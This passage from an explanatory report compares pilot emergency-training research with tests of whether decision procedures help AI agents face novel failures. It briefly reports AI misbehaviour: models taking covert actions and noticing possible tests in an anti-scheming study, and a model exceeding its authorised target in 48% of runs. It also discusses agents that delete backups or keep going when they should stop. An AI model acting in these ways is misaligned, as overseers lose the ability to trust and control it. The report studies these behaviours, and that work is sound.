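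In 2018 the researchers tested less predictable training with another 20 airline pilots. The simulator behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft largely unfamiliar to the pilots. Each pilot flew 14 practice runs with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. The ten pilots in the control group knew beforehand what would fail and repeated the same few versions. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the failures and varied their timing, the side affected and the wind. These pilots heard only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first run of each pair. Practice took about half an hour in both groups.

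The main test took place at a different airport with a short runway. During take-off, the right engine gradually lost 60% of its thrust. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. Below about 80 knots, the control surfaces could not counter the unequal thrust. The pilots had practised managing unequal thrust, but they had to work out for themselves how to land with it. They could keep the speed high until touchdown, or use little power and descend more steeply.

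Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in flight. When their speed fell to 80 knots, pilots in the control group had the working engine at 56% of full throttle on average, and those with varied practice had it at 19%. Three pilots in the control group reacted to the loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

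The effect is very large, but the experiment was small and the test came almost immediately after the practice. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice, so they had already experienced the main danger. The difference remained significant when the researchers excluded those three.

Before the main test, the pilots had faced a different surprise. After take-off, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. The practice runs had not prepared either group for this. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to name the problem and the control group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups found the problem about equally hard to understand.

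The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise alike, and with ten pilots in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, both results fit the explanation that varied practice taught the pilots how unequal thrust affects an aircraft, and that they could apply this knowledge in a new situation. There is no sign that the practice made them better at handling surprises in general.

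### COOL and its effect on immediate actions

Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, which arises when information doesn't match a person's expectations, from startle, a rapid stress response to something sudden or threatening. Startle can badly impair flying. Vector (2017), a New Zealand aviation safety magazine, reports an experiment by Wayne Martin in which 18 pilots heard a startling noise during an approach. Five responded well, while seven were badly affected, two of whom landed from unstable approaches. The noise included a fire bell, but there was no fire, so some pilots may have been confused rather than startled.

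Procedures such as FOR-DEC start with the facts, which a startled pilot may be unable to take in. The COOL routine is meant to restore that ability first:

1. **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
2. **Observe.** Call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing, without trying to explain them yet.
3. **Outline.** Form a hypothesis about the problem or, if the cause isn't clear, describe how the aircraft is behaving.
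4. **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out, which may include testing the controls.

Landman and colleagues taught COOL to 12 airline pilots. Another 12 practised handling the same failures but weren't taught COOL. All 24 then flew four test scenarios: flaps that extended on only one wing, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall alarm after a bird strike, and a faulty airspeed indicator. The researchers checked each pilot against a list of criteria, and the table shows the average share met.

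| Criteria | With COOL | Without COOL |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The COOL pilots made significantly better decisions than the control group, but their immediate actions were significantly worse. When the flaps failed, for example, all 12 control pilots kept the aircraft from banking more than 40 degrees, but only eight COOL pilots did. After the cargo shift, five of 11 COOL pilots flew higher than instructed to gain a safety margin, compared with one of 11 control pilots.

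No pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. Pilots could still make good decisions, because one who knew only that the nose tended to rise could gain height or avoid extending the flaps. This is encouraging for novel failures, where the cause may not become clear in time.

The routine harmed pilots' immediate actions partly because they started it too early. Although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first, five of the eight pilots with usable recordings began calling out readings before they had recovered from the violent pitch-up after the cargo shift. Since these pilots knew the experiment was about the routine, they may have been unusually keen to use it.

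Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023), in *Easy as ABC*, tried a shorter routine, Aviate, Breathe, Check (ABC), which puts flying first. They taught it to 13 pilots and compared them with a control group of 12. In the cargo scenario, pilots rated ABC more useful than an earlier group had rated COOL, although the COOL ratings used a different scale. ABC had no significant effect on performance. With uneven flaps, six of 11 ABC pilots and five of 12 control pilots selected the normal landing setting, which made the aircraft much harder to control. The researchers measured performance only by this decision, so they didn't establish whether ABC avoids COOL's harm to immediate actions.

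Pilots' approval is a poor substitute for such measurements. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM gave forty pilots a session on a similar technique, which the pilots rated 8.3 out of 10. Landman and colleagues point out that the pilots' task was to carry out the technique properly, not to make the best decisions.

### Li's course for military pilots

Cadets in Taiwan's air force also made slower, though better, decisions after the short course on SHOR and DESIDE. The course was part of a longer programme, described in *Aeronautical Decision-making (ADM) Training* (Li, 2006), that began with an analysis of the air force's accidents. To find out what pilots needed to learn, Li classified the causes at four levels, from the pilot's own unsafe acts up to supervision and the organisation.

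Li recommended combining the course with simulator practice, and noted that nobody yet knew whether the gains would last into operational flying.

Li and Landman found similarly, in very different experiments, that deliberation improved decisions that allowed time for it but interfered with actions that didn't. A training programme therefore has to teach when to start a procedure as well as how to follow it.

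### Evidence-based training

Airlines have moved partly away from fixed drills. Traditional checks require pilots to repeat a standard list of manoeuvres, such as handling an engine failure on take-off. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, published a manual for an alternative called evidence-based training. Airlines that use it choose what crews practise by studying accident reports, flight data and observations of ordinary flights.

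Instructors assess general competencies, including problem solving, workload management and manual flying. A training module starts with a realistic flight that reveals a crew's weaknesses. The crew then practises manoeuvres that need physical skill and works through scenarios designed to develop the competencies. The manual also advises instructors to vary the type and timing of events so that crews don't become too familiar with particular scenarios.

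The word "evidence" refers to how airlines choose the training content, not to experiments showing that the method works better against novel failures. The evidence comes from past events, so airlines can use it to bring training closer to current operations, but not to predict what a new aircraft will do next year.

### What carries over to AI agents

A language-model agent has no breathing or muscle tension to control, so the instruction "Calm down" is of no use to it. An agent can lose track of a relevant line in a very long log, but shortening the log and organising it better would fix this, whereas pausing would not.

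Observing before explaining carries over better to AI agents. An agent that writes down the readings before it names a cause is less likely to collect only those that fit its first guess. The equivalent of putting Aviate first is to reach a holding state before starting to analyse. Software has an advantage over a pilot flying alone, who has to do both jobs, because a separate program can freeze writes to a database while the language model is still reasoning.

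Agents share the weakness that Casner and colleagues found in people. A developer can easily build a simulator in which every fault produces an error message, occurs alone and has a solution. An agent trained there may rely on all three regularities, and it gets no practice with silent faults, simultaneous faults or faults that it should leave to a person.

### Varied simulated failures

AI agents can get varied practice from a simulator that generates many different failures. Changing file names and server addresses is easy, but it mainly teaches the agent to ignore irrelevant details. Giving the same symptom several causes is more useful, because false familiarity arises when different failures look alike.

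Consider the payment agent again. In a simulator where every timed-out payment has failed, the agent learns to retry at once, since checking the supplier's account takes time and never changes the outcome. Now suppose that one timed-out payment in a thousand has actually gone through, that a double payment costs 2,000 dollars, and that checking costs one dollar. Retrying blindly costs

$$0.001 \times 2000 = 2$$

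dollars on average, so the agent should check. But the probability that 1,000 practice timeouts contain no such case at all is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. A simulator that copies real frequencies may therefore never show the agent why checking is worthwhile. The designer has to make rare, costly cases more common in training than in reality. But an agent that learns exaggerated frequencies may then check too much, so the designer also has to penalise unnecessary checks.

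Training under varied conditions can prepare a robot for new ones. In an early example from 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube in simulations where friction, sizes and other physical properties constantly changed. The real hand still worked, though less well, with a rubber glove on or with two fingers tied together, neither of which had occurred in training.

The training method also affects how well language models cope with change. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to follow directions through a city. It had to answer with compass directions such as "north" in training and with relative ones such as "left" in the test. Training it to imitate worked examples lowered its accuracy on individual steps under the changed rule from 81% to 1%, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct results, raised it to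 92%. In a card game where the face cards changed value, imitation lowered the success rate from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15%.

The changed rules were absent from training, which makes this a better test than most. But the researchers stated them in the prompt, so the model didn't have to discover that anything had changed. Singh and colleagues tested agents on hidden changes, which are closer to a novel failure, but didn't train any models on them. Their agents recovered most of their lost performance once they knew what had changed, so practice at detecting and diagnosing hidden changes seems more useful than further practice at repair.

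### Practising recovery from errors

An agent trained only on successful runs gets little practice recovering from mistakes. A developer can provide some by taking a successful run, altering one action or one tool's output, and letting the agent continue from there. For example, if the developer changes a configuration file halfway through a recorded repair, the agent has to notice that the service no longer starts, undo the change and finish the repair.

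The injected mistakes have to resemble those the agent will face. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that imitating recorded corrections worked poorly, partly because a model's own mistakes differ from the recorded ones. They instead rewarded a model for improving its own first answers. Before this training, revising its answers to mathematics problems lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, revising raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

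The model is old, and it was tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on. The result is therefore stronger evidence that practising recovery helps with familiar errors than that it helps with novel ones.

Recovery training can also teach an agent to keep trying when it should stop. If the agent can fix every injected error, persistence always works in training, and the agent may then persist in a real failure that it can't fix. Some practice failures should therefore be impossible to solve within the agent's permissions. In those cases, training should reward the agent for leaving the system in a safe state and accurately telling a person what it tried. The reward also has to reflect any damage the agent causes along the way. Otherwise, an agent that deletes the only backup and then restarts the service would count as a success.

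### Training the procedure or stating it in a prompt

A developer can write a decision procedure into an agent's instructions in a few minutes, and can read and correct it later. But the agent may choose an action first and fill in the procedure's headings afterward, as some crews do with FOR-DEC.

Training might change how the agent decides, depending on what the developer rewards. If the agent is rewarded for writing six paragraphs with headings, it will learn to write them, but this may not change its decisions. Rewarding good results on varied failures encourages the agent to use the steps that help, though it may also learn to skip steps that only occasionally matter. It is sensible to reward the result and also check a few intermediate facts, such as whether the agent confirmed that a backup existed before it deleted anything.

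Some evidence suggests that a model can learn to apply written principles outside its training situations. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about principles against covert actions. In 26 evaluations chosen to differ from the training, the o3 model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which may account for part of the improvement. The principles concerned honesty, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to diagnose faults or invent options in the same way.

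The practice runs should also include routine work and emergencies in which the agent has to act before it deliberates. Otherwise it may deliberate when it should act, like the pilots who began calling out instrument readings while the aircraft was still pitching up. Finding out whether training works better than a prompt would require comparing the two on the same unfamiliar failures.

### The limit of variety

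In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to search them all and write a checklist for each. They add that pilots can't train for every unusual event either, so pilots need to be able to solve problems flexibly. A server with hundreds of interacting programs presents the same difficulty.

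Varied training widens the range of familiar failures, but good results within that range don't show whether the next failure will fall inside it. Suppose a simulator draws from 50 types of fault with equal probability. After 1,000 runs, an agent will almost certainly have met every type several times and may handle all of them well. The chance that the simulator's next fault is of a new type is then practically zero, but we can't infer from this how likely the agent is to meet a type outside the simulator that the designer never thought of.

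Records from real operation are more informative. A standard estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the probability that the next event is of a kind never seen before at

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded events and $N_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If a company has recorded 200 incidents, and 30 kinds of incident have each occurred once, about 15% of its incidents should currently be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which a major software update can invalidate overnight. It also depends on how finely the company divides incidents into kinds.

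Adding those 30 kinds to the simulator would prepare the agent in case they recur, but the 15% refers to incidents of kinds not in the record. The company can't write a training scenario from that figure, but it can use it to decide how much to spend on holding states and on having a person available.

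## Testing whether a procedure helps an AI agent

To find out whether a decision procedure helps an AI agent, researchers need failures that are new to the agent and a fair comparison with an agent without the procedure. Each published test below provides only one of these.

### Aircraft emergencies without the handbook

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents as copilots in a simulated cockpit. The captain flies while the agent reads the instruments and works the switches. The 73 tasks cover 12 kinds of emergency, such as engine failures and electrical fires, in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44.

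The agent can't set an outcome directly. To put out an electrical fire, it has to cut the power, close the vents and use the extinguisher, and the simulator then works out whether the fire is out. A run succeeds only if the agent reaches every goal in the aircraft's handbook procedure without breaking a safety rule. If it breaks a rule and later repairs the damage, the run still fails.

Each of twelve models attempted every task three times, for a total of 2,628 runs. The models had no handbook text and could not look up a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs and solved 53.4% of the tasks on all three attempts. The weakest succeeded in 12.3% of its runs.

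Two thirds of the 1,604 failed runs met the critical goals but left other required steps undone. Another 32% missed a critical goal, and about 1% completed everything but broke a safety rule. Agents often omitted steps they took in other runs of the same task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this was true of 88% of the omitted steps. A checklist would help more with these lapses than a decision procedure would, because a checklist lists the steps.

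Yuan and colleagues also read all 557 failed runs from four models. In 39% of them, the agent gave a reason for an action that contradicted the handbook. Several sensible-sounding reasons recurred across models.

| Emergency | What agents did, and why | What the handbook requires |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire (Cessna) | Opened the vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on | Open the vents only when the fire is out |
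| After the electrical fire (Cessna) | Left cabin heat, the standby battery or the avionics off, as a precaution | Restore them if the flight needs electrical power |
| Electrical fault (Cessna) | Left the first avionics circuit on for navigation and radio | Switch it off to reduce the load |
| Engine fire (Piper) | Closed the flap that lets cooling air through the engine, to starve the fire | Open the flap |
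| Propeller turning too fast (Piper) | Shut the engine down because its speed control seemed to have failed | Keep the engine running, with less throttle and airspeed |

Stronger models also had trouble with these emergencies. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on the 20 tasks where such reasons were common, compared with 80% on 20 other tasks that the weakest models found about equally hard.

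In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro decided that the standby battery should stay on during an electrical fire, so the fire kept burning. It then read the warning display five times, and the fire warning was on each time. The agent supposed that the light might stay on until somebody reset it, so it opened the vents and restored the power. Dismissing the warning would have been harder if the agent had decided before checking what a fire warning would mean.

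Each of these emergencies has a written procedure, so none is a novel failure. The handbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training, and the agents were instructed to recall the standard procedures. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent acts without being given a checklist. It also doesn't compare agents with and without a decision procedure, since all of them had the same instructions.

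Still, the results are a reason for caution about novel failures, where an agent has to rely on general knowledge. Here, that knowledge led to plausible actions that were wrong for the particular aircraft.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer to testing agents on novel problems. Its turn-based games have no instructions, so an agent has to discover what its moves do and what the goal is. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

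On 3 September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The model's best scores were 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter.

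| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, although low reasoning effort did worse there than no reasoning.

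OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why. OpenAI investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the game went on, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra suggest the same explanation.

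Comparisons can also mislead when the models run in different harnesses, the software surrounding a model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

A test of decision procedures could easily go wrong in the same way. An agent that follows FOR-DEC writes down the facts and its options. If the harness keeps only written notes, the procedure may appear to improve the agent's decisions when it has only given the agent a memory. Agents with and without the procedure should therefore have the same memory.

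The ARC-AGI-3 results don't show whether a decision procedure helps, because the two harnesses differ in what they preserve, not in any steps they prescribe. When Astra could run its own code, it took some of the relevant steps unprompted, writing programs that modelled a game and checked their predictions against what happened.

The games also lack much of what makes a failure difficult. Their rules and goals are fixed, and a bad move damages nothing outside the game. An agent also knows from the start that it doesn't know the rules, while the payment agent described earlier is in a worse position because it assumes it understands what a timeout means.

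### Agents with and without a structure

Researchers have compared structured and unstructured agents directly, though mostly on familiar kinds of task. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 failures in applications made of many small, connected services. An agent had to name the component that caused each failure. Three simple harnesses let the model investigate as it liked, while five published agents followed procedures that their designers had partly fixed in advance.

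Averaged over three models, the simple harnesses named the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases, and the published agents did so in 16% to 53%. In one case, a shopping-cart service couldn't connect to the inventory service, and its log recorded the error 609 times. A model that saw the log correctly named the inventory service. One of the published agents, FoA, can choose only among the steps of its built-in procedures, so if the matching procedure doesn't include reading the logs, it never sees such an error.

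This is good evidence against fixing in advance which data an agent may read. It is weaker evidence against FOR-DEC, which requires the agent to establish the facts but lets it choose where to look. The agents also differed in ways other than structure, and they only had to diagnose the failure, not decide what to do about it.

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested something closer to a decision procedure. His agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write a program, test it and compare the result with the prediction. The agent used this cycle to design a program that finds patterns in DNA, and the program outperformed a standard tool. In a preregistered experiment, he then removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

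Seven of ten versions of the cycle failed to beat sampling attempts from the same model. The full procedure did worse than sampling and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

Smith concludes that the agent's success came from sampling and selection. But he worked alone on a single kind of problem, one where a program could easily score every attempt. A server agent can't try 50 repairs on the only copy of a database and keep the best. Structure might help more when an agent has only one attempt, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

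Other comparisons favour structure. *From State to Action* (2026) divides an agent's use of software tools into four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. Removing the orient stage reduced performance the most, especially when the agent lacked information it needed. In *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (2025), a model with structured guidance on reasoning about crashes got 99.7% of cases right. Its errors were all in one type of answer, but without the guidance it made errors in all four types. In both studies the designers knew the kind of task beforehand and could fit the structure to it.

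### Is it the structure or the extra computation?

A procedure usually makes an agent write more, and the extra computation could account for any improvement. For example, *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) compares a single request for a diagnosis, a repair and a risk assessment with three requests, one for each. The second method calls the model three times as often, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dividing the work from that of making more calls.

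Comparing a team of agents with a single agent raises the same measurement problem as testing a decision procedure. Several researchers have equalised computation in such comparisons. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of a planner, an executor and a critic did 1.5 percentage points better than one agent with equal computation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team got two to three times as much computation, it tied with the single agent.

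*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with multi-agent systems on questions that require several facts. *PACE* (2026) summarises the results by thinking budget, measured in tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). With 100 tokens, a debate between several copies of the model scored 7.7 points higher than the single agent, but neither method had enough tokens to finish its reasoning. With 1,000 tokens or more, the single agent scored 2.3 to 3.5 points higher.

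A procedure sometimes keeps its advantage when the systems compared use equal computation, which rules out extra computation as the explanation. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) reports that a workflow of several agents, which the paper's method improves during use, beat a single agent by 7 to 12 points when both could take the same number of turns.

### When more deliberation hurts

More thinking can make an agent fail at tasks it would otherwise complete. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compared reasoning levels in eight models. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but the models failed some tasks they had solved with less effort.

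In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), coding agents received reports of bugs that didn't exist, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5.4 mini changed nothing in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest effort, which is not a significant difference. Telling the agent that it could leave the code alone helped more. This modestly supports including waiting in every list of options by default.

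An interruption partway through a task can be harmful too. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple condition for when stepping in is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would fail without help, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

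$$pr - (1-p)d$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

Suppose a decision procedure fixes 30% of the runs that would have failed but causes 10% of the runs that would have succeeded to fail. It then helps overall only if the agent would otherwise fail more than a quarter of the time. If the agent fails half the time on novel failures, the procedure raises its success rate there by 10 percentage points. If it fails 5% of the time on routine work, the procedure lowers its success rate there by 8 points. A test that included only hard cases would not show this loss. The gains reported in the paper were much smaller, at 1 to 3 points at best.

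There is also some reason to expect a prompted check to help in novel failures. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found that language models check their reasoning much less on loosely defined problems than on well-defined ones, while people check about equally on both. But this doesn't show that prompting models to check more would improve their results.

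### Fixes that work only where somebody tuned them

*How LLM Decision Agents Break*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats a fix that works in one situation as unproven elsewhere. Its method is to find the smallest realistic situation in which an agent reliably breaks a stated rule, and develop a fix for that failure. An "intervention-transport test" then measures what the fix makes worse in other situations. For example, an instruction to confirm every payment might stop double payments but make the agent miss deadlines for urgent ones.

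*AgentTether* (2026) describes a method that monitors an agent as it works and intervenes when the agent seems to be going off course. The method helped most with banking tasks but made no difference with airline bookings, where legitimate exploration can look like a mistake.

Written instructions are also hard to transfer. In *SkillEvolBench* (2026), agents adapted procedures to the tasks they had practised but didn't reliably produce procedures that worked on new ones. In *SkillsBench* (2026), instructions supplied to the agents raised their success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points. Instructions that agents wrote for themselves before the task lowered their success rate by 8 to 12 points compared with no instructions.

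Self-written instructions can work if they come from experience. *Learning by Doing* (2026) compiled instructions from runs confirmed as successful, and models' pass rates on a set of banking tasks then rose from 13%–46% to 22%–53%. In a novel failure, an agent has no successful run to learn from, so it is closer to the SkillsBench agents that wrote instructions beforehand.

FAMA is a method that chooses fixes based on an agent's observed failures. In *FAMA*, Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) first ran an ordinary agent on simulated customer-service tasks. Other language models classified its failures into four types, such as breaking the company's rules or stopping too early. FAMA then picked helpers for the most common failures and ran the agent again. One helper extracts the relevant rules from the company's policy, and another keeps a record of the conversation.

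On airline booking and retail order tasks, FAMA beat three other methods by averages of 4.6 to 11.6 percentage points. The largest gain reported on any benchmark was 27%. Choosing the helpers mattered because using all of them could do harm. With the model Qwen3-32B, an agent without helpers completed 35.0% of the retail tasks, a system that always used all its helpers completed 26.9%, and FAMA completed 40.5%. On the airline tasks, however, the same model did better with a simple method that alternates between reasoning and acting (30.4%) than with FAMA (26.8%).

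These gains are evidence that targeted help works for known weaknesses. Saeidi and colleagues seem to have chosen the helpers based on failures on the same tasks they used to measure the improvement, which makes the result less informative about new tasks. They also acknowledge that FAMA may not fix failures that none of its existing helpers address.

Fixes sometimes transfer to new settings. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) derived a tool from common mistakes in diagnosing online services, and the tool raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points in all 14 combinations of benchmark, model and agent software tested. Those combinations all involved the same general task, whereas FOR-DEC has to transfer much further, from practised failures to ones that nobody has described.

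### Designing the missing test

A convincing test would start with invented systems, so that no public document could describe their failures. Suppose the test's designers write a storage program that deletes a file's older copies whenever somebody renames the file. An agent sees a familiar symptom, a damaged file, and responds in the usual way by renaming it to set it aside, which destroys the good copies.

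The designers then have to check that the failure is novel to the model. They can show the model only the first symptom, ask for a repair without letting it investigate, and repeat this in 20 fresh sessions. If one answer works, they should look more closely, and if several do, the model already has a response that fits. If none works, the model's chance of guessing a working repair is probably below 15%, because at 15% the probability of 20 misses would be only about 4%. The designers should also search the agent's files for any document that contains the answer.

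Each failure also needs a safe solution. Yuan and colleagues checked their tasks by confirming that an agent that did nothing scored zero and that a reference solution succeeded without breaking a safety rule. The missing test could use the same checks. As in training, some failures should be impossible to repair within the agent's permissions.

Researchers would run each failure under four conditions. Half of the agents would follow a procedure such as FOR-DEC, and the other half would get the same tools, memory and computing budget but no prescribed steps. Within each half, some agents would choose from a supplied list of options and the others would invent their own. The list should contain at least one workable option, mixed with tempting bad ones.

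Suppose the success rates came out like this:

| | Supplied options | Self-generated options |
|---|---|---|
| With the procedure | 80% | 52% |
| Same budget, no procedure | 70% | 50% |

These invented figures would suggest that the procedure helps an agent compare options but does little to help it find them. The researchers could check this by counting how often agents listed a workable option and, when they did, how often they chose one.

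Giving each method equal computation is difficult. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* compares methods by the budget the researchers requested, because the recorded token counts proved unreliable. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes equal-budget comparisons from those that let each method run naturally and then measure its cost. The missing test needs equal budgets to isolate the effect of structure, but a company deciding whether to use a procedure would also want to compare methods running naturally. The test should also account for time, so the simulated disk should keep filling while the agent thinks.

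The researchers should score harm separately from success. Suppose the procedure raises the success rate from 50% to 60% but also raises the share of runs that cause serious damage from 2% to 6%. If a success is worth 1 and serious damage costs 5, the average value falls from

$$0.50 - 5 \times 0.02 = 0.40 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.60 - 5 \times 0.06 = 0.30$$

so the procedure makes matters worse despite the higher success rate. Harm should include lost data, double payments and actions outside the agent's authority, even if the agent repairs the damage later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a company test of the last kind, which presents a model with a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards used in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

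When an agent fails, researchers can restart it from several points in the run. *Before the Fall* uses such replays to tell whether the agent was unable to do the task from the start or got into trouble along the way. A procedure may help in the second case even if it can't make up for missing ability.

### How many runs the test needs

Small tests can't settle the question. To compare two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each condition needs about

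$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

independent runs. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 50% to 60%, this gives

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.25 + 0.24)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

runs per condition. A rise from 50% to 70% needs about 90, and a rise from 50% to 55% needs more than 1,500.

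In *When Skills Don't Help* (2026), agents attacking practice computer systems succeeded in 35 of 45 runs without written instructions and in 38 of 45 with one set of instructions. The difference of about 7 percentage points isn't statistically significant, but with 45 runs per condition, the experiment could have reliably detected only a rise of about 19 points or more, even if all the runs were independent. The result is therefore weak evidence that the instructions don't help.

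The formula also assumes that every run tells the researchers something new. Three attempts at one failure are less informative than one attempt at each of three failures, because an easy failure tends to produce three successes and a hard one three defeats. If the two conditions use different failures, the number of runs has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per failure and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same failure. With three runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so each condition needs about 770 runs on 257 different failures.

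A correlation of that size is realistic. GPT-5.6 Sol had a success rate of 72.6% in AeroCopilotBench. If its runs had been independent, it would have succeeded three times in a row on 38% of the tasks, but it did so on 53.4%. The published totals imply a correlation between 0.2 and 0.5.

Researchers can reduce the number by using the same failures in every condition, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. This is hard with pilots, who remember the first flight, but a language-model agent can start each run with no memory of the others. About 95 failures, each run three times per condition, would be enough to detect an average rise of 10 points if the correlation is 0.5 and the procedure's effect varies between failures with a standard deviation of 20 points.

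Other questions need more data. To detect that the procedure helps 10 points more with supplied options than with self-generated ones, researchers need about 770 independent runs in each of the four conditions, because they are comparing two differences. Because serious damage is rare, detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes roughly 1,140 runs per condition.

The computation is affordable. GPT-5.6 Sol used about 54,000 tokens per run in AeroCopilotBench, so four conditions of 770 runs would take about 166 million tokens. Even at $50 per million tokens, the price TNW gives for GPT-6 Astra's output, the runs would cost about $8,300. It is harder to write a hundred or more failures that are really new and to keep them secret. They need to stay secret because the next models may learn them in training once they are public.
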